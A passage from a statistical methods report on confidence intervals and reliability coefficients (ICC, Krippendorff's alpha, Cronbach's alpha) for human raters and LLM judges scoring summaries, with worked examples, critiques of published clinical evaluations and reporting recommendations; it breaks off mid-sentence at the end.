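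The Spearman-Brown formula converts both limits of the interval for the mean rating into limits for a single rater. For the six-by-four example, this turns 0.68 to 0.99 into 0.34 to 0.95, the interval for ICC(3,1). Reporting both intervals adds no information, because either can be calculated from the other. In *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)*, two reviewers scored how complete incident reports were. The ICC was 0.689 for one reviewer (0.577 to 0.772) and 0.816 for the mean of two (0.732 to 0.872). Applying the formula to the first interval gives the second, narrower one (own calculation).

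According to the documentation of *ci.icc*, an R function that calculates both intervals, they also assume that the raters are parallel, meaning that all raters' scores have the same variance and every pair of raters has the same covariance. This assumption is doubtful for the six-by-four ratings, where rater 4's scores vary much more than the others'.

### Agreement with only a few raters

ICC(2,1) has no exact interval of this kind because it depends on three mean squares, including the one between raters (JMS). Fleiss and Shrout published an approximation in 1978, using a method that F. E. Satterthwaite had devised for sums of variances. It treats the weighted sum of JMS and EMS as if it were one mean square, and works out how many degrees of freedom that mean square would have. The formula in Shrout and Fleiss can be rearranged as

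$$\nu = \frac{(x+y)^2}{\dfrac{x^2}{k-1}+\dfrac{y^2}{(n-1)(k-1)}}$$

where $x = k\hat{\rho}\,JMS/EMS$ is the raters' part, $y = n(1+(k-1)\hat{\rho}) - k\hat{\rho}$ is the residual part and $\hat{\rho}$ is the estimated ICC(2,1).

For the six-by-four example, *x* is 36.9 and *y* is 10.1, which makes $\nu$ = 4.8. This is well below the residual's 15 degrees of freedom because the raters' part is much larger and has only three. The interval for ICC(2,1) runs from 0.02 to 0.76, and for ICC(2,4) from 0.07 to 0.93 (own calculations). We can therefore infer almost nothing from these ratings about how well four other raters would agree.

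Scoring more summaries would not remove the uncertainty in ICC(2,1), which also depends on the number of raters. If the same four raters scored an unlimited number of summaries and the three variance estimates stayed the same, ICC(3,1) would be known exactly, but the interval for ICC(2,1) would still run from 0.03 to 0.49. Four raters are too few to estimate the variance in severity precisely, and its true value could be anywhere from a third of the estimate to 14 times as large. With 20 raters, the interval for ICC(2,1) would run from 0.17 to 0.39 (own calculations).

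With two raters, the estimate of how much raters differ in severity depends on a single difference between two averages. This may explain why two similar ICCs had very different intervals in *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions*, where two raters scored chatbot answers with several questionnaires. The ICC was 0.850 (interval 0.761 to 0.908) on one questionnaire and 0.834 (interval 0.447 to 0.931) on another. Intervals for consistency ICCs this similar would be about equally wide. If these are agreement ICCs, the second interval is most likely wider because one rater was harsher on that questionnaire.

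### Resampling for Krippendorff's alpha

No formula gives the distribution of Krippendorff's alpha for every distance function, so evaluators usually use a bootstrap. They treat the summaries in the study as if they were the whole population and draw new samples from them. The first version of the R package krippendorffsalpha, which Hughes described in 2021, works as follows:

1. Calculate the expected disagreement, $D_e$, from the original table.
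2. Draw *n* summaries at random from the *n* in the table, putting each one back before the next draw. Some summaries will appear several times and others not at all. Each summary keeps all its scores, because separating them would destroy the agreement.
3. Calculate the observed disagreement for the new table, $D_o^*$, and from it a new coefficient, 1 − $D_o^*$/$D_e$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the new coefficients are the limits of the interval.

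The weakness of this method is that step 3 keeps $D_e$ fixed. The table below shows Krippendorff's alpha for two of the possible draws from the six-by-four example, first with $D_e$ fixed and then with $D_e$ recalculated for each draw (own calculations).

| Summaries drawn | $D_o^*$ | Recalculated $D_e$ | Alpha with $D_e$ fixed at 14.69 | Alpha with $D_e$ recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5 | 11.44 | 16.51 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
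| 1, 3, 3, 4, 6, 6 | 11.94 | 11.29 | 0.19 | −0.06 |

The first draw includes the best and the worst summary twice each, so its summaries differ a lot. Those in the second draw are more alike. With $D_e$ fixed, the two values of alpha are almost the same, because the calculation ignores how much the summaries in each draw differ. If the study were really repeated, the amount of difference between summaries would vary too.

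In a second paper (2022), Hughes tested this procedure on the three simulated designs he used to measure bias, which have 16, eight and four summaries. Coverage was good when the true reliability was low, but it fell quickly as reliability rose, to levels that Hughes considers generally unacceptable. Recalculating $D_e$ for every draw improved coverage greatly but still left it much too low. Hughes attributes the low coverage to repeated rows, which make a resampled table less varied than the original. On average, a draw from 16 summaries contains about ten different ones, and a draw from four contains fewer than three (own calculation).

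His alternative is a jackknife, which leaves out one summary at a time instead of drawing at random. It uses the logarithm of the ratio of BMS to the mean square within summaries (WMS), because the logarithm is closer to a normal distribution than the coefficient itself and its variance is more stable. If $\eta$ is the logarithm for the full table and $\eta_{-i}$ the logarithm without summary *i*, each summary gets a pseudovalue:

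$$\dot{\eta}_i = n\eta - (n-1)\,\eta_{-i}$$

The variance of the pseudovalues, divided by *n*, estimates the variance of $\eta$. The confidence limits for $\eta$ are its estimate plus or minus the standard error times the critical value of a *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. If $\theta$ is the ratio of BMS to WMS at one of these limits, the corresponding limit for the coefficient is ($\theta$ − 1)/($\theta$ + *k* − 1).

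In the six-by-four example, $\eta$ is 0.58. It falls to 0.16 without summary 2 and rises to 0.89 without summary 1. The standard error is 0.60 and the *t* value for five degrees of freedom is 2.57, so the limits for $\eta$ are −0.95 and 2.12. These convert to an interval from −0.18 to 0.65 around an estimate of 0.17. The F-based interval for ICC(1,1), which is nearly the same coefficient, is −0.13 to 0.72. The bootstrap with fixed $D_e$ gives a narrower interval, about −0.1 to 0.4 (own calculations).

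In Hughes's simulations, the jackknife's coverage was very close to 95% for all three designs. On Krippendorff's main example, with 12 units and nominal distances, the bootstrap with fixed $D_e$ gives an interval of 0.459 to 1.000, and the jackknife gives 0.228 to 0.951. The bootstrap's upper limit is 1 because the observers disagreed on only three of the units. About 3% of bootstrap draws contain none of these three, which makes alpha exactly 1, and the interval cuts off only the top 2.5% of draws (own calculation).

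### Why the simulations disagree

In 2021, Hughes judged that the bootstrap with fixed $D_e$ performs well in a wide variety of circumstances, though the paper gives few details of the simulations. He compared it with Krippendorff's bootstrap, which also keeps $D_e$ fixed but draws individual pairs of scores instead of whole summaries. Five raters produce ten pairs for every summary, and drawing the pairs separately treats them as independent. In one of Hughes's examples, 95% intervals from Krippendorff's procedure had a coverage of 74%. In simulations with 100 subjects, Zapf and colleagues found that its median coverage was 60%.

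Zapf and colleagues therefore resampled whole subjects and recalculated everything, including $D_e$. They simulated nominal ratings by three, five or ten raters in 81 scenarios, and coverage was close to 95%. The same procedure did poorly in Hughes's second paper, but Hughes had at most 16 subjects, while Zapf and colleagues had 50 to 200. In their simulations, coverage also improved with more subjects, and it was lower with three raters than with five or ten. In three scenarios with 100 subjects and half the ratings missing at random, coverage was still about 94%.

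More summaries solve the problem of repeated rows, but they don't make it safe to keep $D_e$ fixed. For normally distributed scores and many summaries, the interval with fixed $D_e$ is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

times as wide as it should be, where $\rho$ is the true reliability of one rater's score (own algebra). The number of summaries does not appear in this expression. With four raters, the width is right when the reliability is one third, but only 59% of what it should be when the reliability is 0.8, and coverage is then about 75%. Hughes considers the older method adequate for large datasets. However, in his own example with 365 days of readings from seven air-quality monitors, the jackknife interval was still 31% wider.

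An evaluator with at least 50 summaries can therefore resample whole summaries and recalculate $D_e$ each time. With fewer, the jackknife is safer. According to R-universe's *Package 'krippendorffsalpha'*, that package now uses Hughes's newer method by default. The icr package's R-universe page shows that it returns results from both Krippendorff's bootstrap and a non-parametric one. For one-way ICCs, the software guide *Confidence-interval methods* describes another bootstrap, which resamples whole subjects and also works when some have more ratings than others.

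All of these methods resample only the summaries, so the interval shows how Krippendorff's alpha might vary if the same raters scored other summaries. Researchers, however, usually want alpha to describe a scoring procedure that anyone could follow. An evaluator needs more raters to learn how much alpha depends on them.

### The PDSQI-9 intervals

For the accuracy ratings on the PDSQI-9 form, *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* reports these values:

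| Coefficient | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ICC(3,5) | 0.791 | 0.790 to 0.793 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.791 | 0.724 to 0.845 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.394 | 0.220 to 0.565 |

The first two rows show the same coefficient, so their intervals should be the same, but the interval for Cronbach's alpha is 40 times as wide as the ICC's. With 117 summaries and five raters, the F-based interval for 0.791 matches the published interval for Cronbach's alpha to within 0.001. An interval as narrow as the ICC's would require well over 100,000 summaries (own calculations).

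The paper does not explain the narrow interval, but a mistake in using the software could have produced it. The researchers cite the R package psych, whose ICC function has a setting called "alpha" for the width of the interval. In the source code (*R/ICC.R*), alpha is a significance level with a default of 0.05. Someone who mistakes it for the confidence level and enters 0.95 gets a 5% interval, which should contain the true value only one time in 20. For the accuracy ratings, a 5% interval runs from 0.790 to 0.793 or 0.794, depending on how the 0.791 was rounded. The same setting also reproduces the narrow ICC intervals for the other seven attributes, within rounding (own calculations). This is strong circumstantial evidence of the mistake, but only the researchers' code could confirm it.

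A known error in psych is too small to be the cause. According to the package's manual page on R Documentation, its author changed the formula several times. From version 1.9.5 in 2019 until version 2.2.2 in 2022, the function left 5% in each tail, so its 95% intervals were actually 90% intervals. For the accuracy ratings, this error would have given an interval of 0.74 to 0.84 (own calculation). Evaluators who used those versions should recalculate their intervals.

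The overall values have the same problem. The August 2025 journal version of *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* still gives an ICC of 0.867 with an interval from 0.867 to 0.868 in its abstract. If this is a 5% interval, it is too narrow even for 117 rows, which would give 0.866 to 0.869. It fits a table of 936 rows, in which each of the 117 summaries appears once for each of the eight attributes (own calculations), which supports the guess that the researchers stacked the attributes.

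The overall Cronbach's alpha of 0.879 has an interval of 0.867 to 0.891. This confirms that it came from a larger table than the 118 rows of the factor analysis, which would have given about 0.84 to 0.91. The interval can't show which larger table was used, because the 936 stacked rows with raters as columns and the 779 rating sheets with attributes as columns would both give 0.866 to 0.891 (own calculations).

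To compare the correct interval for accuracy with Krippendorff's alpha, we have to convert it to the reliability of a single physician. The converted interval is 0.34 to 0.52, around an estimate of 0.43. Krippendorff's alpha is 0.39, and its interval of 0.22 to 0.565 includes that whole range, so the small difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance.

The interval for Krippendorff's alpha is also about twice as wide. The F-based method would give an interval that wide with only about 32 summaries (own calculation). The difference may arise because the F-based method assumes normally distributed scores, while the median accuracy score was 5, the top of the scale. If a few clearly inaccurate summaries supply most of the variance, the coefficient depends heavily on how many of them a sample includes. A bootstrap accounts for this, unlike the F-based method. Of the two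 intervals, the one from 0.724 to 0.845 is therefore the right one for the mean of five physicians, but it may still be somewhat too narrow.

### Summaries that share a source document

All the methods so far assume that the summaries are independent, but in many benchmarks they are not. SummEval's 1,600 summaries come from 100 articles, and the opinion-summary benchmark has 14 summaries for each of 50 products. If an article is confusing, most of its summaries may be poor, and raters may disagree about all of them for the same reason. A second summary of the same article then adds less information than a summary of a new article.

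If each row of the six-by-four table appeared ten times, the table would have 60 rows but no new information. ICC(3,1) would still be 0.71, but its F-based interval would shrink from 0.34–0.95 to 0.62–0.80 (own calculation). Summaries of the same article are somewhere between copies and independent summaries, so they have the same effect to a lesser degree.

Ignoring the grouping of summaries by source understates the variance of the estimate by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of summaries per source and *r* is the correlation between the contributions that two summaries of the same source make to the coefficient. With 16 summaries per article, even a correlation of 0.1 gives a factor of 2.5. The 1,600 summaries would then be equivalent to about 640 independent ones, and the interval should be 1.6 times as wide as one that ignores the grouping (own calculations).

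The remedy is to resample whole groups. For SummEval, an evaluator would draw 100 articles with replacement from the dataset's 100, take all 16 summaries of each article and their scores, and calculate the coefficient from the resulting table. An article drawn twice contributes 32 rows. The rest of the procedure is unchanged. Resampling whole articles preserves whatever the summaries of an article have in common, without requiring an estimate of *r*.

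The relevant sample size is now the number of source documents. An evaluation with 200 summaries of ten documents has only ten groups, so a bootstrap is likely to give intervals that are too narrow, as it did in Hughes's simulations with few summaries. A jackknife that leaves out one document at a time, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of documents minus one, should do better (own inference).

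The same reasoning applies to stacked attributes. If the overall PDSQI-9 values do come from 936 rows, each summary has eight scores in those rows, and the evaluator should draw whole summaries with all eight. SummEval's 16 systems are also a small sample, which limits conclusions about models in general.

### More summaries or more raters

For a consistency coefficient, adding summaries usually narrows the interval faster than adding raters. The next table shows F-based intervals, calculated for this report, for an ICC(3,1) estimate of 0.43, the value for one physician's accuracy scores.

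| Summaries | Raters | Scores needed | 95% interval for ICC(3,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 150 | 0.26 to 0.62 |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 0.31 to 0.56 |
| 120 | 2 | 240 | 0.27 to 0.57 |
| 120 | 5 | 600 | 0.34 to 0.52 |
| 120 | 10 | 1,200 | 0.36 to 0.51 |
| 240 | 5 | 1,200 | 0.37 to 0.49 |

Quadrupling the number of summaries roughly halves the width of the interval. Going from two raters to five also narrows it a lot, but adding more raters after that helps little. With 120 summaries, even an unlimited number of raters would only narrow the interval to 0.37–0.50, which is no better than five raters achieve with 240 summaries. This is because 120 summaries leave uncertainty about how much summaries vary in general, even if the quality of each one is known exactly.

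For planning, a standard large-sample formula is accurate enough:

$$\text{standard error} \approx (1-\rho)\,\bigl(1+(k-1)\rho\bigr)\sqrt{\frac{2}{k(k-1)(n-1)}}$$

It reproduces the standard deviations of 0.024 and 0.016 that *Measured or Real?* gives for 1,000 units. If the total number of scores is fixed, the standard error is smallest with about 1 + 1/$\rho$ raters per summary (own algebra). That is three or four raters for an attribute with a reliability of 0.43 and about eight for one with a reliability of 0.15. With 600 scores and a reliability of 0.43, the margin of error is about 0.09 with two, three or five raters, 0.11 with ten and 0.14 with twenty (own calculations).

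For agreement, measured by ICC(2,1), the number of raters limits precision however many summaries there are. When raters differ in severity, an evaluator who wants to generalise to other raters should recruit more raters. Each rater can score only some of the summaries if the evaluator uses a method that handles incomplete ratings.

The hospital-call study was too small to estimate agreement precisely. With 31 summaries and two raters each, an ICC(3,1) of 0.43 would have a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.68, even if the same two people had scored every summary (own calculation). The raters actually came from a pool of seven, and *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* reports a weighted kappa for each pair. These values ranged from −0.23 to 1, with an average of 0.19. Much of that range could be due to chance, because each pair shared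 only one or two summaries if the study used all 21 possible pairs.

A wide interval also affects how many raters an evaluator should plan for. Shrout and Fleiss recommend basing the number on the lower limit of the interval from a pilot study, not on the estimate. If $\rho_L$ is the lower limit for one rater and $\rho^*$ is the lowest acceptable reliability for the mean, the number of raters is

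$$m = \frac{\rho^*(1-\rho_L)}{\rho_L(1-\rho^*)}$$

rounded up. The earlier figure of 12 physicians for a reliability of 0.90 in the PDSQI-9 accuracy scores used the estimate of 0.43. The lower limit of 0.34 implies 18, and the upper limit of 0.52 only nine (own calculations).

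## Choosing and reporting a coefficient, for human raters and LLM judges

The right coefficient depends on what the evaluator will do with the scores. This table, compiled for this report, covers the most common uses.

| Use of the scores | Coefficient | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| One rater decides whether each summary passes | ICC(2,1) | Share of pass-or-fail decisions on which two raters agree |
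| A panel's mean decides whether each summary passes | ICC(2,*k*) | ICC(2,1) |
| The same panel ranks summaries by its mean score | ICC(3,*k*) | ICC(3,1) |
| Raters score different but overlapping sets of summaries | ICC(*Q*,$\hat{k}$) from a random-effects model | Variances for summaries, raters and residual |
| Raters sort summaries into unordered categories | Krippendorff's alpha, nominal | Share of ratings in each category |
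| Researchers check whether attributes rise and fall together | Cronbach's alpha, attributes as columns, one rater at a time | Correlations between the attributes |

### Pass marks and rankings

In the PDSQI-9 study, one physician's accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.43. If the scores are normally distributed, the pass mark is at the mean and the physicians are equally severe, two physicians would make the same pass/fail decision on 64% of summaries, compared with 50% by chance. Two panels of five physicians, each using its mean score, would agree on 79% (own calculations).

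The standard error of measurement, the square root of the error variance, is also useful when there is a pass mark. Unlike an ICC, it is in points on the rating scale and does not depend on how much the summaries differ. In the six-by-four example, it is √(5.24 + 1.02) = 2.5 points for one rater's score, so a summary that scores one point above the pass mark could easily have failed with another rater.

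To rank models, an evaluator compares averages over many summaries, so scores too unreliable for judging single summaries can still show which model is better, as long as each rater scores equal numbers of summaries from every model. Spreading the same number of ratings over more summaries makes these averages more precise. Suppose each model's summaries have a standard deviation of one point in quality, one rater's reliability is 0.43, and each model receives 250 ratings. The standard error of a model's average is 0.16 points with five raters for each of 50 summaries, and 0.10 with one rater for each of 250 summaries (own calculations). More summaries do not correct for a rater's preference for one model's style, so the evaluator still needs several raters.

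The choice of coefficient can also decide which LLM judge looks best. When Croxford and colleagues used language models to score PDSQI-9, they tested GPT-4o with and without example ratings in its prompt. Without the examples, its ICC was higher (0.730 against 0.698), as was its Krippendorff's alpha (0.574 against 0.532), but its Gwet's AC2 was lower (0.771 against 0.809). These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but a researcher who had not chosen a coefficient in advance could have argued for either prompt.

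### Verbal labels

Many papers translate coefficients into words such as "good" or "substantial". Three scales are common.

| Scale | Made for | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Koo and Li (2016) | ICCs | Below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, above 0.9 excellent |
| Krippendorff | Krippendorff's alpha | Below 0.667 inadequate, 0.667 to 0.800 enough for tentative conclusions, 0.800 or more reliable |
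| Landis and Koch (1977) | Kappa | Below 0 worse than chance, up to 0.20 slight, 0.40 fair, 0.60 moderate, 0.80 substantial, 1.00 almost perfect |

For the accuracy ratings on PDSQI-9, the ICC of 0.791 is "good" on Koo and Li's scale, while the Krippendorff's alpha of 0.394 is inadequate by Krippendorff's standard. The ICC converts to 0.43 for a single physician, which is "poor" on the same scale, so most of the contradiction disappears.

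Koo and Li use the same labels for the reliability of single scores and of means, so researchers can get a better label by averaging scores from more raters. A single-rater reliability of 0.50 is on the border between "poor" and "moderate". The mean of three such raters has a reliability of 0.75, the threshold for "good", and the mean of nine has a reliability of 0.90, the threshold for "excellent" (own calculations).

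They also recommend applying the labels to the confidence interval instead of the estimate, but many papers that cite them overlook this. For the mean of five physicians' accuracy scores, the interval is 0.724 to 0.845, so the reliability is "moderate to good". For one physician, the interval is 0.34 to 0.52, which is "poor to moderate".

Koo and Li suggest using at least 30 varied samples and three raters. That is a sensible minimum, but it is often too small to place reliability in a single category. With 30 summaries and three raters, an ICC(3,1) of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.86 (own calculation), which covers most of the moderate and good ranges.

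Labels such as "almost perfect" do not transfer from one coefficient to another. Suppose the physicians' consensus is 3 for half of a large set of summaries and 4 for the other half, and an LLM judge always scores one point higher. The judge never gives the right score but puts the summaries in the right order. ICC(3,1) is 1.00, AC2 with quadratic weights is 0.85 and interval Krippendorff's alpha is 0 (own calculations). On the Landis and Koch scale, the AC2 counts as almost perfect agreement, but an alpha of 0 means no agreement beyond chance. Ten Hove and colleagues warn that the label for a single dataset can range from poor to almost perfect, depending on the coefficient.

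Researchers nevertheless apply the Landis and Koch labels widely. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) describes the best PDSQI-9 judge's ICC of 0.818 as "almost perfect agreement". On Koo and Li's scale, 0.818 is "good", and the corresponding value for a single column of scores, 0.69, is "moderate".

Landis and Koch called their own divisions arbitrary, and Koo and Li write that no standard values exist for acceptable reliability. Thresholds for Krippendorff's alpha also vary. Bentley and colleagues required 0.70, and *Rating Roulette* cites 0.8. An evaluator can instead base the threshold on what the decision requires, such as how often two raters may disagree about whether a summary passes, and set it before collecting the ratings.

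### Ratings revised after discussion

A coefficient calculated after raters have discussed their scores can pass almost any threshold. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All*, Siledar, Nath and colleagues (2024) had three master's students score 13 summaries of the reviews of each of 32 products. The students rated seven attributes from 1 to 5, for a total of 8,736 ratings. Whenever two students' scores were two or more points apart, all three discussed the summary until their scores were within one point. Average Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.50 to 0.80, which the paper describes as an improvement from moderate to substantial agreement, using bands that match the Landis and Koch scale.

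The rule could have produced most of this increase. Suppose two people ignore the summaries and choose scores from 1 to 5 at random, which gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0. They then resolve every gap of two or more points by meeting in the middle, turning 1 and 5 into 3 and 3, or 1 and 4 into 2 and 3. Interval alpha rises to 0.79. If one of them instead moves just enough to leave a one-point gap, it rises to 0.75 (own calculations). The 0.80 is therefore not evidence that the students' first scores were better than random, although they were much better.

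Revised ratings also hide differences between attributes. In the first round, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.34 for specificity to 0.64 for aspect coverage. In the second, it was between 0.73 and 0.86 for every attribute. A reader who saw only the second-round values would not know that the students initially had very different ideas of what made a summary specific.

After discussion, the raters' errors are also no longer independent. If one rater misreads a review and persuades the other two, the reliability formulas count the shared error as true variance.

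Siledar and colleagues took the two-round procedure from SummEval. *Rating Roulette* reports that the experts' agreement in SummEval rose from 0.413 to 0.713. The revised scores may still be a better reference for testing an LLM judge, but their reliability is unknown unless a second panel separately scores and discusses the same summaries. An evaluator with only one panel should report the first-round coefficient and how many ratings changed.

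### An LLM judge as one more rater

Evaluators commonly compare an LLM judge with people either by adding it to the ratings table as another rater or by checking its scores against the human panel's mean, median or most common score. The second method usually gives a higher coefficient, because a panel's combined score contains less random error than one person's.

Bentley and colleagues used both methods in their study of chatbot safety. Three clinicians from a pool of six rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five dimensions. The clinicians' Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77. It was 0.76 when GPT-4o joined them as a fourth rater and 0.81 when the researchers compared GPT-4o with the clinicians' consensus. Counting disagreements between individual raters gives a fair comparison of the model with the clinicians. Clinicians disagreed with each other in 229 of 1,350 pairs of ratings, and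 GPT-4o disagreed with a clinician in 232 of 1,350. The model was therefore about as close to a clinician as another clinician was, and the 0.81 doesn't mean that it agreed with clinicians better than they agreed with one another.

When the panel is large, adding an LLM judge to it is as insensitive a test as replacing a physician with the judge. The judge's share of all pairs of raters falls from half when it joins three people to a quarter when it joins seven. Croxford and colleagues found no significant change in the ICC when they added GPT-o3-mini to their seven physicians. But if each physician has a reliability of 0.57, even a rater who scores at random would lower the ICC for the mean rating only from 0.90 to 0.86 (own calculation). An evaluator should therefore compare the average agreement between the judge and each person with the average agreement between people.

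GPT-o3-mini's ICC of 0.818 is also weak evidence of agreement on any single attribute. Its confidence interval is consistent with about 310 rows rather than 40 (own calculation), so the researchers probably stacked the attributes, as they seem to have done for the physicians' overall values. On a second task, summarising patients' diagnoses from progress notes, the ICC was 0.710, or 0.55 for a single column if this ICC has the same form as the first (own calculation). Each evaluation took the model 22 seconds and cost five cents, compared with ten minutes and about $50 for a physician. At that price, a moderately reliable judge may still be useful for screening.

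A coefficient can also hide the errors that matter most. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest agreement with the clinicians' consensus, at 0.82, but detected only 77% of the clinicians' ratings of high potential for harm. GPT-5.2 had lower agreement, at 0.78, but detected 85%. On this evidence, GPT-5.2 is the better of the two for a safety check.

Pakull and colleagues tested six open-weight models as judges on German clinical texts. In two of their four datasets, clinicians had scored model-written summaries on criteria adapted from PDSQI-9. One dataset had 105 summaries of medical reports, and the other had 97 of nursing records. The judges' average AC2 ranged from 0.62 to 0.87 for the reports and from 0.69 to 0.86 for the nursing records, mostly "substantial" or better on the Landis and Koch scale. But replacing the clinicians with one of the better-aligned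 judges, gpt-oss-120b with example ratings, changed 57.2% of the scores.

Some of these changes are unavoidable, because a single clinician would also often differ from the panel. The average human error was 0.53 points on the report summaries. But the judge's errors on a given attribute mostly went in one direction. On average, it scored the report summaries 1.31 points too high for succinctness and 0.66 points too high for accuracy, but 0.48 points too low for thoroughness. A developer relying on it would probably try to make the summaries longer when the clinicians wanted them shorter. The average signed difference on each attribute shows such errors, whereas AC2 gives a difference of one point on a five-point scale nearly full credit.

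### Repeated runs of one model

Researchers often run an LLM judge several times and calculate a coefficient with the runs as raters. This measures self-consistency, or how closely the model repeats its own scores. A model's biases, such as a preference for long summaries, are the same in every run, so the formulas count their effects as true differences between summaries.

The four judges in the study by Bentley and colleagues agreed with themselves much better than with the clinicians. All values are Krippendorff's alpha.

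| Judge | Five runs of the same judge | One run and the clinicians' consensus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Self-consistency can be much lower. *Rating Roulette* had three open-weight models label each summary three times as consistent or inconsistent with its source. Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3. The next table shows each model's accuracy against human labels, calculated separately for consistent and inconsistent summaries and then averaged.

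| Judge | One run, average | Majority of three runs | No random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Turning off random sampling should, in principle, make a model perfectly self-consistent, giving the same answer every time. But accuracy fell slightly for all three models. Taking the majority answer from three runs helped a little because it removed some random errors, though it could not remove errors that a model makes in every run.

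Self-consistency is still worth reporting, because a judge that can't reproduce its own scores can't agree closely with anyone else's. However, the evaluator should not list repeated runs as separate raters. With three people and five runs of one model, ten of the 28 pairs of columns would compare the model with itself. The evaluator should combine the runs into one column before calculating agreement, using the same number of runs that will be combined when the judge is used later.

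### The correlation ceiling

Many studies report the correlation between an LLM judge's scores and the mean scores of a human panel. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found 13 studies with correlations from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. These values are hard to compare because random error in the human scores limits how high each correlation can be.

Suppose the panel's mean is the true quality of a summary plus random error that is unrelated to the judge's scores. The error does not change the covariance between the judge and the panel, but it increases the panel's standard deviation. The true quality's standard deviation is $\sqrt{R_k}$ times that of the panel's mean, where $R_k$ is the reliability of the mean, so

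$$\text{corr}(\text{judge, panel mean}) = \text{corr}(\text{judge, true quality}) \times \sqrt{R_k}$$

A judge's correlation with true quality can't exceed 1, so its expected correlation with the panel's mean can't exceed $\sqrt{R_k}$. If the panel's mean has a reliability of 0.50, even a perfect judge would have an expected correlation of 0.71. For PDSQI-9, this limit depends heavily on the attribute and the number of physicians (own calculations).

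| Attribute | Ceiling with one physician | Ceiling with the mean of five |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Accurate | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Comprehensible | 0.41 | 0.71 |

The review's median correlation of 0.69 would be almost perfect for comprehensibility with five physicians as the reference. If the panel had a reliability of 0.90 instead, the same correlation would mean that the judge's scores account for only about half of the variance in true quality (own calculation).

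Evaluators can estimate the correlation with true quality by dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling. With an observed correlation of 0.60 and a panel reliability of 0.50, the estimate is 0.60/√0.50, or about 0.85. This correction magnifies sampling error and can produce values above 1, so evaluators should report the uncorrected value as well.

Comparing the judge with a person is often more useful. For the PDSQI-9 accuracy scores, one physician's scores should correlate at about 0.57 with the mean of the other four (own calculation). A judge whose scores correlate at 0.65 with the same four-person means would do better than a typical physician, even though 0.65 may look low.

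The reliability in the formula must be ICC(3,*k*) if the same raters score every summary, or a coefficient that counts differences in rater severity as error if the raters vary between summaries. Han and colleagues had three of four evaluators rate each of 60 model-written interpretations of interview excerpts. They reported both the single-rater reliability (0.49 to 0.55) and the mean-of-raters reliability (0.74 to 0.78), which many papers do not do. But they labelled them ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,*k*), which require the same raters throughout.

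A correlation can exceed the ceiling in a small sample. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), two annotators rated each of 12 dialogues between medical trainees and a simulated patient. Their ICC for coherence was −0.04, which implies a ceiling of zero, but their mean ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with an LLM judge's ratings. With so few dialogues, neither figure is precise. If the ICC is a one-way coefficient for a single annotator, its interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.52, and at the upper limit the ceiling would be 0.83 (own calculations). One or two unusual dialogues may also have raised the correlation, since the rank correlation was only 0.45.

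The judge's correlation with the panel can exceed the ceiling in large samples too, if the judge shares the panel's errors. When people and the judge both reward fluent writing instead of accuracy, that shared preference makes their scores correlate, so a high correlation is not evidence that the judge can detect mistakes.

A correlation ignores any constant difference between the judge and the panel, so it doesn't show whether a pass mark can be applied to the judge's scores. The same is true of an ICC calculated after standardising the scores. For *MedHELM* (2025), a medical benchmark, 20 clinicians scored model responses from two datasets, with at least two clinicians per response. The researchers standardised each rater's scores, which removes differences in severity and in how much of the scale raters use, and then calculated ICC(3,2) between the clinicians' mean and the mean of a jury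 of language models. Pakull and colleagues cite a value of 0.47 for this comparison. If that is the ICC(3,2), the single-measure value, ICC(3,1), is 0.31, which is roughly the ordinary correlation between the two means (own calculation).

When a study compares models, its sample size is the number of models. Han and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.60 between the judge's and the evaluators' average scores for five models. An approximate 95% interval runs from −0.60 to 0.97 (own calculation), so the study can't show whether the judge ranks models as people do.

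### What to report

Koo and Li ask for the software, the model, whether the ICC is for a single rater or a mean, whether it measures agreement or consistency, and a confidence interval. Evaluations of summaries need some further details. For each attribute, a report should give:

- **Design:** the number of summaries and source documents, the number of raters per summary and in total, and whether the same raters scored everything.
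- **Coefficient:** the exact form, the software and its version, and the distance function for Krippendorff's alpha.
- **Values:** the reliability of one rater's score and of the mean of *k* raters, with a note of which one matters for the intended use.
- **Interval:** the confidence level, the method and, for a bootstrap, whether it resampled summaries or source documents.
- **Severity:** each rater's average score, or the variances for summaries, raters and residual.
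- **Score distribution:** the share of ratings at each point on the scale, because near-uniform scores can make every coefficient low.
- **Missing ratings:** how many, why, and whether the calculation dropped incomplete summaries.
- **Discussion:** whether raters discussed their scores, with the coefficient from before they did.
- **LLM judges:** the model version and prompt, the number of runs and how the evaluator combined them, the human score used for comparison and its reliability, and the average signed difference from it.

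For the six-by-four example, supposing that the scores are for accuracy on a ten-point scale and will be compared with a pass mark, the report could read:

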